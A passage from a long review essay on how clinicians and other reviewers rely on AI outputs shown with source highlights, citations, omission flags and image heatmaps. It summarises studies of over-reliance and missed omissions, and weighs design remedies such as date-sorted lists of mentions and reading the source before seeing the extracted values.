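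Other differences favour clinicians. They know which values are plausible, and they have more reason to care about an error than a student judging a maths problem. The students had to follow a calculation or count events in a text, whereas many extracted values appear word for word in the record. Links can help a lot when the source plainly contradicts the AI, as they did for the patients in *Traceable Text*. The students' texts were also short enough to read in full, but a reviewer with a record of 202 reports might not check a value at all without highlights.

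Some evidence on expertise comes from teaching. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, participants who saw them made more wrong decisions than a control group that saw none, whatever the format of the suggestions. Highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance. Tutors resisted wrong suggestions better than the other participants when they saw highlights or only the AI's label. With only the label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 76%. The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw written reasoning alone. Expertise seems to protect people somewhat, but the tutors still followed most of the wrong labels.

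### Physicians and citations that seemed to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished specialist training. The study's system, CORA, retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. The questions came from medical exams, not patient records.

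Each physician answered 16 questions, which gave 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, in which software had highlighted the relevant sentences. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answers.

Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one physician did worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no control group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

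Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good changes from bad ones:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

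Ideally, both would be 100%. Overall they were 64.3% and 64.6%, but they differed sharply depending on whether the physician had judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

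Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 cases when no passage did. These numbers are small, but the confidence intervals for how often physicians kept their right answer are far apart (17% to 53% with such a passage, 79% to 100% without one).

The comparison does not prove that the passages changed anyone's mind, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. The physicians rated the passages themselves, after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final decision. A physician who was already unsure may have been more willing both to call a passage supportive and to switch answers, while one who was certain of the right answer may have read the same passage more critically. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and every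 passage had highlights, so it cannot separate the effect of the citations or the highlights from that of the answer.

Answers were more often right when physicians thought the passage supported them. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions whose passage was rated supportive and 65.8% of the others. But these percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers seemed to have support, so a clinician who trusted only supported answers would still have accepted nearly half of the errors.

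Switching to CORA's answer was also a better choice than the low rate of resistance suggests. When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions (84%) with apparent support. A physician with no other way to find the answer would have been sensible to switch. Fok and Weld judge the strategy rather than the outcome, and by that standard many of the 15 harmful changes were reasonable decisions.

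A convincing highlight may be more dangerous in extraction than in these exam questions. Chanda and colleagues argue that no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer, so a careful enough reader might have noticed the lack of support. In a patient record, the source itself can be wrong or out of date, and a passage can then support a wrong value, as does the letter that gives the invented patient's ejection fraction as 35%. CORA's highlighting software also was not given the answer CORA had chosen, whereas an extraction system picks a span because it fits the value. Finally, the physicians had committed to their own answers before they saw CORA's, but someone reviewing a table of extracted values normally has not done so.

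The problem may extend to images, since Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to defer to both right and wrong diagnoses.

### Trust in sources that few people open

People in both of these experiments had the evidence in front of them, but in ordinary use many never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some participants the citations were web pages relevant to the answer, and for others they were random pages from other people's questions. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address.

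Non-random citations increased trust by an estimated 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. Random citations increased it by about 0.13 points, which is a very small effect. Five citations did not increase trust significantly more than one.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. For the rest, they saw only a number in brackets and could not have known whether the cited page was relevant. Participants trusted answers less when they looked at the citations, but this may be because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Average trust was 7.55 when they looked at random citations, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so looking seems to have removed the small advantage in trust that random citations had.

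Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how often people accepted wrong answers and got a more encouraging result. They gave 308 adults in the United States hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with an AI's answer to each question. The AI's answer came with three clickable web sources, a written explanation, both or neither.

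| Answers that participants agreed with | Neither | Sources only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| AI was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions with surprising answers, so people in the baseline condition, which had no sources, agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by six. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, agreement with wrong answers increased instead.

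This is probably because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they could contradict a wrong answer. Forty-five participants wrote that they overruled the AI when its sources contradicted its answer. People clicked on a source for only 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources and no explanation. If the whole effect came from those who clicked, about one in three of them changed their mind.

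Participants who saw sources still accepted 68.2% of the wrong answers, and the sources made them more confident even when the AI was wrong. Adding a written explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit. Showing a model's reasoning beside each source highlight might have the same effect.

### Cheap checks that miss the error

In maze experiments with 731 participants in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for their view that people check an AI's answer when the effort seems worthwhile.

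In each maze, an AI recommended one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes but not in the easy or medium ones, where solving the maze alone took less effort. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") took a lot of work to follow and did not help. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. Over-reliance also fell when participants earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

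Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Their evidence is a table of 29 earlier comparisons. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so the results may have influenced their judgments.

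CORA would fail this test, because physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time, while the published ratings imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions with three raters. The cited passages made physicians more accurate, but did not help them catch enough of CORA's errors to outperform it.

Nguyen and colleagues' result is harder to explain by effort alone. Highlights cut the time students needed by a quarter, so checking apparently took less effort, yet students accepted more wrong answers. A difference from the maze task may explain this. Every wrong path in the mazes crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the path would find the error. In the maths problems, the highlights made it easier to confirm that each number came from the question, but a student could do that and still miss the faulty step.

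A small formula can include both effort and what the check reveals. Let *q* be the share of values that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that reading the highlighted span would expose, *L* the cost of accepting an error, and *c* the cost of reading the span. Reading is worthwhile if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*

When 5% of values are wrong, and reading the highlighted span takes five seconds and reveals half of the errors, reading saves time overall if each accepted error creates more than 5 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 200 seconds of work. If the span reveals only a tenth of the errors, the threshold rises to 1,000 seconds. If the model also improves until only 1% of values are wrong, the threshold rises to 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

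Many clinical errors do far more harm than that, so reading the span would still be worthwhile. But reviewers notice how long reading takes and can't directly know *s*, which will probably fall as automatic checks and better models remove the obvious mismatches.

The experiments broadly fit this account when arranged by what the evidence revealed.

| Experiment | What people could see when the AI was wrong | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
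|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | A path that crossed a wall | Less acceptance with the path |
| Factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | Web pages that often contradicted the answer | 68% with sources, 78% without |
| Maths and reading (Nguyen and colleagues) | In the published examples, accurate facts with a mistake elsewhere | 45% with highlights, 28% without |
| Dermatology exams (Chanda and colleagues) | Sometimes, a passage that seemed to support the answer | 15 of 23 gave up a right answer when a passage seemed supportive, 2 of 25 when none did |

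This arrangement, like Fok and Weld's table, can be criticized for sorting the studies after their results are known. The studies' tasks and participants also differ in many other ways. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers would present both right and wrong advice with supporting evidence, evidence that only concerns the same topic, contradictory evidence, or no evidence. For extraction, clinicians would review real or realistic records that include errors under each of these conditions.

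Making checks quick also does little if people have no reason to check. Moving a mouse over a number takes about a second, but participants in Ding and colleagues' study did it for fewer than one answer in ten. They had nothing to lose by trusting a wrong answer. A cancer registrar has professional reasons to be careful, but after seeing hundreds of highlighted passages in a row that match the extracted values, they may not think the next one is worth reading.

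### Showing the evidence without the answer

Designers could keep the highlight but hide the extracted value until the reviewer has read the source. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a similar idea with people who used an AI assistant to check factual claims, and analysed the claims on which the AI was not very confident. Some displays helped people a lot when the AI's judgement was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Only the display that showed just the evidence and search results, without the AI's judgement, both helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

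Showing passages from the source also seems safer than showing an AI's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers: the full PDF, the passages that best matched the answer, and an explanation from a language model. People with the explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors. They trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, although they did not trust the explanation more than the other aids. For lists and summaries, people were slightly less accurate with the matching passages than with the full PDF, perhaps because a few passages are not enough to check an answer that draws on a whole document.

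The review software could open the September echocardiogram report, highlight the line with the ejection fraction, and ask the reviewer to type the number before seeing the extracted value. It would then show any difference between the two. Because the reviewer could not simply agree with the extracted value, this should catch an error such as a 35% attached to a highlighted "50%". Typing the number would take longer than clicking "accept", so this would make most sense for fields where an error could do serious harm.

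It would not catch a 35% from the October letter. The reviewer would read the copied line, type 35%, and match the extracted value. The two readings would agree, so the value would look better confirmed than before, even though both came from the same outdated line.

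## Finding omitted, outdated and conflicting information

To catch the outdated 35%, the reviewer has to see the September echocardiogram report, but no highlight points to it. When a passage isn't highlighted, the reviewer can't tell from the screen whether the model processed it but left it out, misinterpreted it, or never received it. Finding source passages more accurately would not help, because the highlighted line in the October letter is a correct source for the outdated value.

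Highlights may also draw attention away from unmarked text. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which highlighted areas attracted readers' eyes whether or not they were important. In *The effect of highlighting on processing and memory*, Yeari, Oudega and van den Broek (2017) tracked people's eyes as they read texts with central information highlighted, peripheral information highlighted, or nothing highlighted. People reread the peripheral information less when the central information was highlighted, but their recall of the central information was about the same in all three conditions.

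Yeari and colleagues conclude that highlights influence reading only after the first pass through a text. This is reassuring if a reviewer reads the whole document, but not if they click on a value and go straight to its source, because they then skip the first pass.

### How often physicians noticed omissions

MedAgentBrief, a Stanford tool that summarises hospital stays instead of filling in fields, gives some idea of how common omissions are in practice. A language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*). It then goes through the other progress notes in date order, adds important information, and tags each new statement with its source note. Finally, it looks for unsupported claims, and the software turns the tags into links to the full notes.

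Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot study published in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. Every morning for ten weeks, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received an AI-drafted discharge summary for each of their patients. In their feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88 of the drafts as having no potential for harm.

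The workflow's last step may partly explain this pattern, because it checks the claims in the draft and would not restore missing facts. The percentages are rough. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and only 12 of the 165 they did not use, so the drafts with feedback may not be typical.

The 25% also covers only omissions that physicians noticed. They were treating these patients, so they could compare a draft with what they remembered. A cancer registrar who has never met the patient would have to find the same gaps by reading the record.

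TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study as reporting that the drafts left out plans for stable chronic conditions, failed to convey uncertainty about the diagnosis, or mentioned important details without enough emphasis. The study also reports that physicians could identify these omissions during review and that the omissions did not change immediate decisions. Like the 25%, this finding can't include omissions that the physicians overlooked.

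Other hospitals have seen a similar pattern. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of its source notes. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process only a few notes at once, so newer models should leave fewer gaps. In a Dutch hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that 6.8% of AI summaries had low completeness scores, again because of omissions rather than fabrications.

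One error in Kahl and colleagues' study resembles the outdated ejection fraction. A physician commented that a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, was severe in a cardiology note but moderate in the summary. The note also reviewed earlier echocardiogram reports, so the model may have used an old grade. Kahl and colleagues class the error as a hallucination, but if the model did use an old grade, a highlight could have led to a real sentence containing the word "moderate".

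Clinicians also omit information. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found a significant omission in another clinician's summary. AI drafts can also include information that a physician would have missed. April Liang, one of the Stanford physicians, said that a draft included a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but mattered to the primary care team.

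### Treatments without reasons

A Stanford physician rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, even though its statements were true. The draft noted that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk. A link to the source would have confirmed the switch without correcting the impression that the infection still needed treatment.

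*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a Reddit discussion. A clinician in inpatient rehabilitation had received an AI-written discharge summary that listed the patient's new drugs. It left out the hospital's reasons for choosing an unusual combination of painkillers and a particular dose of an anticonvulsant, whether the patient had had a seizure, and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The clinician needed this missing information, since the medication record already showed which drugs the patient had received.

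This evidence is thin because Atiku and colleagues acknowledge that their finding about missing reasons rests mainly on that one discussion. But Grolleau and colleagues give a comparable example from their tests. A patient had switched anticoagulants, from fondaparinux to apixaban, and the summary mentioned only that apixaban had been started. A doctor reading it later would not learn that the patient had taken fondaparinux, or that it might have failed.

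Data extraction can create the same gap if the form has fields for the drug and the dose but none for the reason. Every value can then be correct and have a supporting span while the reason is lost. Adding a field for the reason would help, but a model may fill it with a plausible guess. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control. According to the simulated record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Requiring a source span for the reason could expose such a guess, because no sentence in the record would state the guessed reason.

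Links to whole notes have an advantage here because a reader who opens the full note can look for the reason in the surrounding paragraphs. In another Reddit discussion that Atiku and colleagues analysed, several clinicians said a summary tool was useful because each statement linked to its note.

### Experts who corrected errors but searched less

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, measured what happens to unmarked text when software marks part of a clinical note. The 18 participants had clinical training; four had finished medical school and 14 were in their third or fourth year. They were asked to mark every medical concept, such as a symptom or a procedure, in sections of hospital notes and give each one a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000.

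In the second stage of the study, some participants started with an unmarked note. For others, the software had already drawn boxes around 76% of the concepts and labeled each one. All of these boxes were in the right place, but 15% of the labels were wrong. One group also saw some boxes around text that was not a medical concept.

Participants were fairly good at judging what the software showed them. The typical participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels and changed or rejected the rest. Those who saw misplaced boxes kept about a third of them. Flags that showed the software's confidence in a label made no noticeable difference.

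When the note came with suggestions, participants were worse at finding concepts the software had missed. The median participant marked 58% of these concepts with suggestions and 74% without. The gap was wider for compound terms (31% with suggestions and 64% without). Everyone whose note had no suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right side of the heart, compared with 46% of those who had suggestions.

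Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so the comparison between groups is weak. Levy and colleagues' comparison of each person's work across stages is better evidence. Nobody had pre-filled boxes in the first stage. Participants who received them in the second stage marked an average of 12% fewer of the harder concepts than before, while those who still had none marked 4% more. Skill did not predict whose marking would fall the most.

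Participants didn't notice the change. In the exit survey, all of them said the boxes made it easier to find the remaining concepts. One participant who wrote about double-checking for unmarked parts had gone from finding 63% of them to 37%.

The suggestions still helped overall. Suppose a note contains 100 concepts and the software marks 76 of them. Going by the medians, a person working alone would miss about 8 of those 76 and 6 of the other 24. A person with suggestions would miss about 1 of the 76 but 10 of the 24. The record becomes more complete, but the remaining gaps are mostly concepts that the software also missed. If developers train a new model on these records, it will learn to leave those concepts unmarked.

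Participants in the experiment marked concepts rather than reviewing a table of values, and their mistakes had no consequences for patients. However, the display was close to source highlighting, with boxes in the original note and values beside it.

### Flagging what a summary left out

CARE, the system from Bedi and colleagues that flags unsupported sentences in AI summaries, also highlights in blue any important source sentences that the summary does not cover. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. The software averages the ratings and highlights a sentence if its scores for being important and for being missing both reach their separate thresholds.

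To choose these two cutoffs, the developers use documents in which GPT-5 has already labelled the omissions. For each document they calculate

*L*(τ, γ) = omissions left unmarked / all omissions

and they want the average of *L* to be no more than 15%. If they tried hundreds of pairs of cutoffs and kept the best, it might look good by luck. They therefore fix the order of the tests in advance. They start with the lowest cutoffs, which mark almost everything, move towards stricter ones, and stop at the first pair that fails a statistical test. Of the pairs that passed, they use the one that marks the fewest sentences.

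This procedure gives 95% confidence that the average stays within the limit for similar documents. It needs at least 19 labelled documents, because even a perfect result on *n* documents gives a p-value of 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 19.

Across five collections, CARE marked 89% to 92% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. To do this, it marked about two of eight sentences in short radiology reports, but 236 of 359 in the longest hospital records, where a reviewer might save little time compared with reading everything. Most long documents still contained at least one unmarked omission.

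The three clinician co-authors who found only about half of the missing content unaided also tried an earlier version of CARE. Each reviewed 25 documents, randomly assigned to appear with or without CARE's marks. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
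| Omissions the clinicians highlighted or CARE marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE marked, even those the clinician passed over, and clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences that CARE had marked. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves is a better measure of whether the marks helped. It rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). One clinician's share rose from 20% to 33%, and another's from 70% to 71%.

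The finished summaries showed no clear benefit from CARE in reducing omissions. In a GPT-5 check of 70 summaries, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE.

CARE's marks did not seem to make clinicians search less, unlike the boxes in Levy and colleagues' experiment. Clinicians using CARE also found 22.3% of all omissions in places that it had not marked. This may be because the clinicians using CARE were asked to look for missing content, while Levy and colleagues' participants could feel that the software had already done much of the work. The CARE study had only three readers, who also helped to write the paper, and that is too few to settle this.

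### Four remedies compared

CARE's blue marks are a form of *reverse highlighting*, which marks source text that the output did not use. Designers could also show "not found" results, list every mention of a value with its date, or have the reviewer read part of the record before seeing the AI's values. These remedies address different errors, as three earlier examples show.

| Remedy | Insulin missing from the drug list | Outdated ejection fraction of 35% | Missing reason for a treatment |
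|---|---|---|---|
| Mark unused text | Marks the insulin line | Marks the September result | Marks the reason if the record states it |
| Show "not found" | No help, since the list contains other drugs | No help, since the field has a value | Helps if the form has a field for the reason |
| List all mentions with dates | Helps if the software searches for every drug | Shows both measurements and the copied line | Little help |
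| Read before seeing the values | Helps if the reader opens the medication list | Helps if the reader opens the September report | Helps if the reader finds the reason |

Marking all unused text covers the most cases but creates the most reading. In a cancer record with 202 reports, nearly every sentence would count as unused. In extraction, unlike summarisation, a form defines what matters, so software could mark only the unused sentences that concern one of its fields, such as every unused mention of an ejection fraction. This would still miss important information that the form has no field for.

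**"Not found" results.** A blank cell could mean that the record contains no value, that the software failed to find it, or that a scanned page was unreadable. A "not found" result should therefore list the documents searched and any that the software could not read. Reviewers may still accept the result too easily. In the first stage of Levy and colleagues' study, some participants saw lists of suggested labels after the researchers had removed the right one. When participants had reason to expect the right label in the list, they searched further only 73% of the time, and some decided that no label existed. In Essen, physicians rejected about 30% of the blank dates they reviewed, so reviewers who trusted blanks would often be wrong.

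A short list of required facts can also help reveal omissions. Grolleau and colleagues had physicians name three facts that each discharge summary must include, and ten language models then voted on whether the summary included each one. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained 48% of these facts, compared with 65% for GPT-4o in the MedAgentBrief workflow. The vote matched the majority opinion of seven physicians at least as well as a single physician's judgement did. However, this method can't detect the omission of facts that the physicians didn't list.

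**All mentions with dates.** This is the most direct remedy for the invented patient's ejection fraction.

| Date of measurement | Ejection fraction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 50% | Echocardiogram report |
| March 2024 | 35% | Echocardiogram report |
| Not stated | 35% | Clinic letter, October 2026 |

The display has to sort these lines by the date of the measurement. If it used the date of the document, the letter would come first and the wrong value would look like the newest. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that AI summaries identify their source documents and dates. *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* contains a similar list, which gives the dates of two positive viral-load results and an undetectable one.

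Such a list could run to hundreds of lines for blood pressure or weight, so the software might open it only when the values conflict in a way that matters. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* proposes something similar for pathology reports. If a new result seems to contradict an earlier biopsy, the software would prompt the pathologist to confirm whether the difference is intentional. Both are untested designs, and they depend on a thorough search. If the software missed the September report, the list would show 35% twice, and the two entries would seem to confirm each other.

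Levy and colleagues propose withholding the software's suggestions during a first round and adding them afterwards, though they did not test this. In the example with 100 concepts, a person who worked alone first would miss about 6 of the 24 that the software had not marked. Adding the suggestions afterwards would reduce the misses among the other 76 to about 1, for a total of about 7, compared with 11 when the suggestions are there from the start. This estimate assumes that people read the whole note first and judge the suggestions just as well afterwards.

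Reading everything first would use up most of the time that extraction saves. Even at three minutes per patient, it would take about 297 hours for the 5,939 patients in Fuchs and colleagues' cancer cohort. Reading first makes more sense for a few high-risk fields, much as EndoExtract requires review of only five. Radiologists could likewise read a mammogram first to look for lesions that software leaves unmarked.

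The reviewer would also need to know where to look. For the current ejection fraction, the software could list the patient's documents by type and date, without any values or highlights. A cardiologist would probably open the newest echocardiogram report, read 50%, and then see that the extracted value was 35%.

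## Highlighting pixels: boxes and heatmaps on scans and medical images

The ejection fraction in an echocardiogram report comes from ultrasound images, and software can mark both the report and the images. A reviewer can check a boxed number in the report by reading it, but cannot check a boxed area of an ultrasound image that way, even though the boxes look much alike. Heatmaps, which colour an image by how much each area influenced a model's answer, are even harder to check.

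| Mark | Example for the invented patient | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Box around a printed value on a scanned page | A box around "50%" on a fax of the September report | Read the number |
| Box or outline around a finding or measurement on an image | An outline of the left ventricle on the ultrasound image | Judge whether the outline follows the heart wall, which takes training |
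| Heatmap of what influenced a classifier | A red glow over the left ventricle, next to the label "reduced ejection fraction" | Judge whether the glow is in a sensible place, which doesn't settle whether the label is right |

A box around a printed value is ordinary source highlighting, with page coordinates from text recognition in place of character positions. An outline on an ultrasound image is different because the value isn't written there. Software traces the ventricle when it is fullest and again when it is emptiest, estimates the two volumes, and calculates

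ejection fraction = (full volume − empty volume) / full volume

If a heart chamber holds 120 ml before it contracts and 60 ml afterwards, its ejection fraction is 50%. If the software's outline of the contracted chamber strays outside the heart wall and it estimates 78 ml instead of 60 ml, the calculated ejection fraction is 35%. A cardiologist might notice the stray outline, but a cancer registrar or research assistant probably would not.

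A heatmap gives clinicians even less to check. Suppose an image-classification model labels the ultrasound "reduced ejection fraction" and the heatmap highlights the left ventricle. The left ventricle is the right place to look whether the ejection fraction is 35% or 50%, so the highlight doesn't show whether the label is correct.

### How software computes a heatmap

The simplest kind of heatmap to explain is the class activation map. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, ends with a coarse grid laid over the image. For every cell *i* of the grid and every visual pattern *k* that the network has learned, it records a strength *A*ₖ(*i*). Many networks then average each pattern over all *N* cells and multiply the average by a weight *w*ₖ for the category in question. With a constant *b*, the score for the category is

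*S* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*N*) Σᵢ *A*ₖ(*i*)

To draw the map, the software leaves out the averaging and gives each cell the value *M*(*i*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*). It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours the high values red. Swapping the order of the two sums in the score gives

*S* = *b* + (1/*N*) Σᵢ *M*(*i*)

The score is therefore the average of the map plus a constant. A four-cell map with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 gets the same score as one with 2 in every cell, even though only the first has a bright spot.

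For this reason, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) argue in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map is not independent evidence about the decision. If the network mistakes a rib for a tumour, the map will highlight the rib, because the mistaken score came from there. A radiologist may still recognise it as a rib.

Other methods work on more types of model. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how much the score would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger. It usually drops negative values, so the heatmap doesn't show evidence against the diagnosis. LIME, much like the deletion tests for text, hides patches of the image in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the changes in the score. SHAP divides the score among parts of the image according to their estimated contributions.

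A map from any of these methods can miss what the model used. It shows a location but not what the model detected there, so a highlight at the edge of a lung could mean fluid, a tube or a letter the technician placed on the film. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In DenseNet-121, a widely used network, the final grid is only seven by seven cells for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels.

The methods also disagree. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method concentrated its heat on the chest. For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME's correlations with them were only 0.06 to 0.45. They cite earlier work in which some heatmaps barely changed after researchers scrambled the model's weights. Their own Grad-CAM maps did change, so those maps at least depended on what the models had learned.

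### Heatmaps beside right and wrong answers

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reveal a model's individual errors. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest radiographs from one American hospital, then tested both models on radiographs from that hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether a radiograph showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so a reliable way to spot them would have been valuable.

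Radiologists had outlined 520 findings on the Stanford images. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how plausible a heatmap looked by dividing the share of its heat inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covered. A map with 80% of its heat in a region covering half the image would score 1.6, and a uniform map would score 1. DenseNet-121's maps had median scores of about 1.6 at every site, for both correct flags and false alarms.

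Filtering flags by this score helped little. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the highest model confidence reduced it to 42.1%. At the original hospital, filtering by heatmap slightly increased the share of false alarms.

No clinicians took part, and the score reflects only whether the highlighted area is in the chest. A radiologist would also consider whether that area covers a suspicious shadow, so people might get more information from the maps than the score measures. But a heatmap in an anatomically sensible place is poor evidence that the diagnosis is right.

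One reason is that anatomy is predictable. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four models that process both images and text. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report on the audit, the heatmaps for typical cases located disease no better than templates averaged from other patients. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, located disease in a way that clearly depended on the image, but only in unusual cases. Chapagai and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The brightest point on DenseNet-121's heatmaps was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the original hospital. In Hanoi, it was in the right place for only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining, a condition that can occur in many places.

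The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* also reports that the models located disease less well when the researchers withheld diagnostic information. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Such a heatmap would be like a citation added after a model has produced its answer.

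Radiologists also differ on what a useful heatmap looks like. In the Hyderabad audit, MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with the areas that radiologists had marked, but the two radiologists who rated the maps preferred MedGemma's broader ones, perhaps because they help in judging how far a disease extends. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), the seven radiologists complained that the highlights were too broad. Five fully distrusted the model, and two leaned towards distrust.

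### Do marks help clinicians reject wrong advice?

A 2024 experiment in *Radiology* compared two ways of explaining AI advice to 220 physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine). Each physician diagnosed eight chest radiographs, looking at each image before seeing advice from an invented AI system. The advice was right for six images and wrong for two. In half of the experimental conditions, it came with *local* explanations, which were boxes around the relevant areas of the radiograph. In the other half, it came with *global* explanations, which showed a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison.

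| | Boxes on the radiograph | Typical image for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians use correct advice, but there was no sign that they helped them resist wrong advice. The small difference for wrong advice could easily be chance, because each physician saw only two such cases. The researchers also calculated how quickly physicians came to agree with the AI, and boxes increased this "simple trust" whether the advice was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite a similar result for heatmaps, but radiologists prepared the boxes in this experiment.

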